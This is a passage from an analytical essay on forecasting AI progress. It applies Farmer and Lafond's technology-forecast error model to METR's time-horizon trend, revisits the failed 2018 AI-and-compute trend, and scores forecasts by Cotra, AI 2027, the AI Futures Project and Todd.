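Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. This seems to be because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Allowing for this as well raises the error factor in the example to about 5.5, although the formula for this case is only approximate with so few years of data.

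Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear power. Real forecasters would probably have done worse, because they could not have known at the start of each series which technologies to leave out.

### Applying the formula to AI

The result depends heavily on K. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for DRAM chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier, roughly following K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly improvement in natural logarithms). This formula gives a K of about 0.95 for the 207-day doubling that Kwa and colleagues found in METR's time horizon, but that extrapolates far beyond the data, where no technology improved so fast.

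METR's own series looks at least as noisy. The record horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, 3.6 minutes a year later, 60 minutes in March 2025 and about 12 hours in early March 2026. In natural logarithms, the yearly gains were 0.03, 2.8 and 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Three gains are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a K of 1 seems more realistic than 0.5. The simple formula then gives an error factor of about 8 after three years, even though the trend fits the series with an R-squared above 0.96.

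AI data also break several of the model's assumptions:

- The drift should be constant, but the time horizon and the ECI both seem to have sped up in 2024.
- Shocks should be permanent. Part of the noise in METR's series is measurement error, which disappears when METR measures the next model better.
- The unit should stay the same, but METR has changed its tasks.
- The correction for an estimated K requires more than three yearly changes. A trend fitted to models since 2024 has about two.

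The method also estimates the drift from only the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. If the newest model's horizon is overestimated by chance, the forecast starts too high and rises too steeply. This matters a lot for this series because its last estimate, in early 2026, ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### A compute trend that failed

The best-known AI trend to fail was in an input, the computation used for training. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. Moore's Law would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI argued that it was worth preparing for the trend to continue, but did not promise that it would.

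Growth at that rate is 11.5-fold a year. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. If the largest training run cost $10 million and computation became 1.5 times cheaper every year, the largest run four years later would cost about $35 billion.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend ended at about the time it was published. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* compared the forecast with the largest experiments up to 2021. It found that compute had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings, so an extrapolation from 2018 would have been more than 500 times too high.

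Any pause in growth was temporary. Training computation doubled about every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold per year since 2020, which implies a doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, growth at that rate multiplies computation by about 3,000, while doubling every 3.4 months would multiply it by about 200,000.

This failure was hard to predict from statistics alone, because the trend line had fitted the data well for more than five years and 18 doublings. METR's time horizon had completed fewer doublings by early 2026. Carey saw the problem by asking who would pay for the next few doublings.

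### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of METR's time horizon have mostly erred in the other direction. The table compares four of them with later measurements. The first two start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025. The last comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025.

| Forecast | Success rate | Prediction | Measurement |
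|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, from early 2025 | 50% | 3 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Four-month doubling, from early 2025 | 50% | 7 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 16 hours for a model from April |
| *AI 2027*, central trajectory | 80% | 3 working weeks at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in April |

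After one year, METR's original seven-month trend underestimated the time horizon by almost a factor of four. It would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the prediction. With K = 1 and six years of data, the standard error for a prediction one year ahead is a factor of 2.9, so a miss of this size is not very surprising. With K = 0.5, the miss would be surprising because it is about two and a half standard errors.

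The four-month trend did better, although it was based on only seven models. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tested, as one would expect if growth rates are stable. When the growth rate has really changed, older data make the forecast worse.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. A few weeks later, METR measured Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR had estimated that each of these tasks would take people longer than eight hours. Cotra then withdrew the forecast and guessed more than 100 hours. This guess is close to a plain extrapolation, because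 a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 96 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will still mean much at that length. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of parts that a team can do in parallel. If AI agents can split up work in the same way, an agent that manages 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

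Another forecast from early 2026 was, by contrast, that growth would slow back to the seven-month doubling by the end of the year. So far, neither the ECI nor press reports on METR's November update show this slowdown.

Still, this forecast is harder to refute than it seems. If the doubling time had lengthened smoothly from 3.5 to 7 months during 2026, the horizon would have grown about sixfold over the year, compared with elevenfold at the old pace. METR's estimates for single models are too uncertain to distinguish reliably between these two growth rates. A doubling time fitted to several years of data would also change little if growth had slowed only in the last few months.

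Other forecasters had also expected a slower year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be considerably faster, partly because AI could complete much longer software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results were easy to check. The author had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now put it at about 20 times. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, compared with METR's estimate of 1.9.

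### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the main example of a forecast that was too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each quantity by its pace relative to the scenario. If the scenario allowed one year for some amount of progress and it took two, the pace is 50%. By the end of 2025, progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure depends on the averaging method; the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%.

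METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published chart, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks roughly accurate against the model but too fast against the chart.

The central trajectory now looks much too steep as well. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from 3 hours in April would take more than five doublings in under nine months, or one every seven weeks. The nine hours that Naam inferred from ECI scores for OpenAI's recent models is about a thirteenth of the prediction, and success on real work at OpenAI is even further behind. An accelerating curve can match the data for most of a year and then miss by a wide margin once it steepens.

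In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some of that rise may be because the project no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the scenario's clearer misses. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then, but the best model reached 74.5%.

The group also relies less on time horizons than it used to. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Nobody knows what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In one of its simple models, the speed-up is 2-fold today, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated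 Coder requires a 20-fold speed-up. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

This target is clearer, but the starting point is much less certain. Estimates of today's speed-up range from 1.04-fold in a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downwards, to 4-fold in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The group's three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed, give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their views. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about 1.5 years earlier.

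### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks at 18 months of forecasts. Many come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. LEAP gives separate results for AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Todd also includes *AI 2027*, statements by company leaders, his own article from March 2025 and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

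Todd compares typical forecasts with outcomes and, for Todd's own formal forecasts, also checks whether the outcome fell within the stated range. These are the main results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
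| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something would happen within six months, 6 to 18 months would have been a good guess.

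The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's five formal forecasts included two clear misses, both of which underestimated the pace of progress. Todd gives two reasons. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's numbers were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had read benchmark scores too literally. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

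Models pass quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range, which also makes some misses look worse than they were. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath, and the result was 94%. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so the forecast was at least a year late, and the score then rose to 94% in nine months. It would be fairer to compare forecasters by their errors in dates than by their errors in percentage points.

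Todd gives good evidence that forecasters erred toward caution about AI over these 18 months, but weaker evidence that they generally do. The questions are not independent, because if the faster growth since 2024 continues, models will beat the forecasts for mathematics, programming and task length together. A dozen misses may therefore have the same cause. Forecasters who had extrapolated training computation in 2018 would have overestimated its growth.

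Some recent forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses AI Digest's survey on progress during 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%, according to the AI Futures Project. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.
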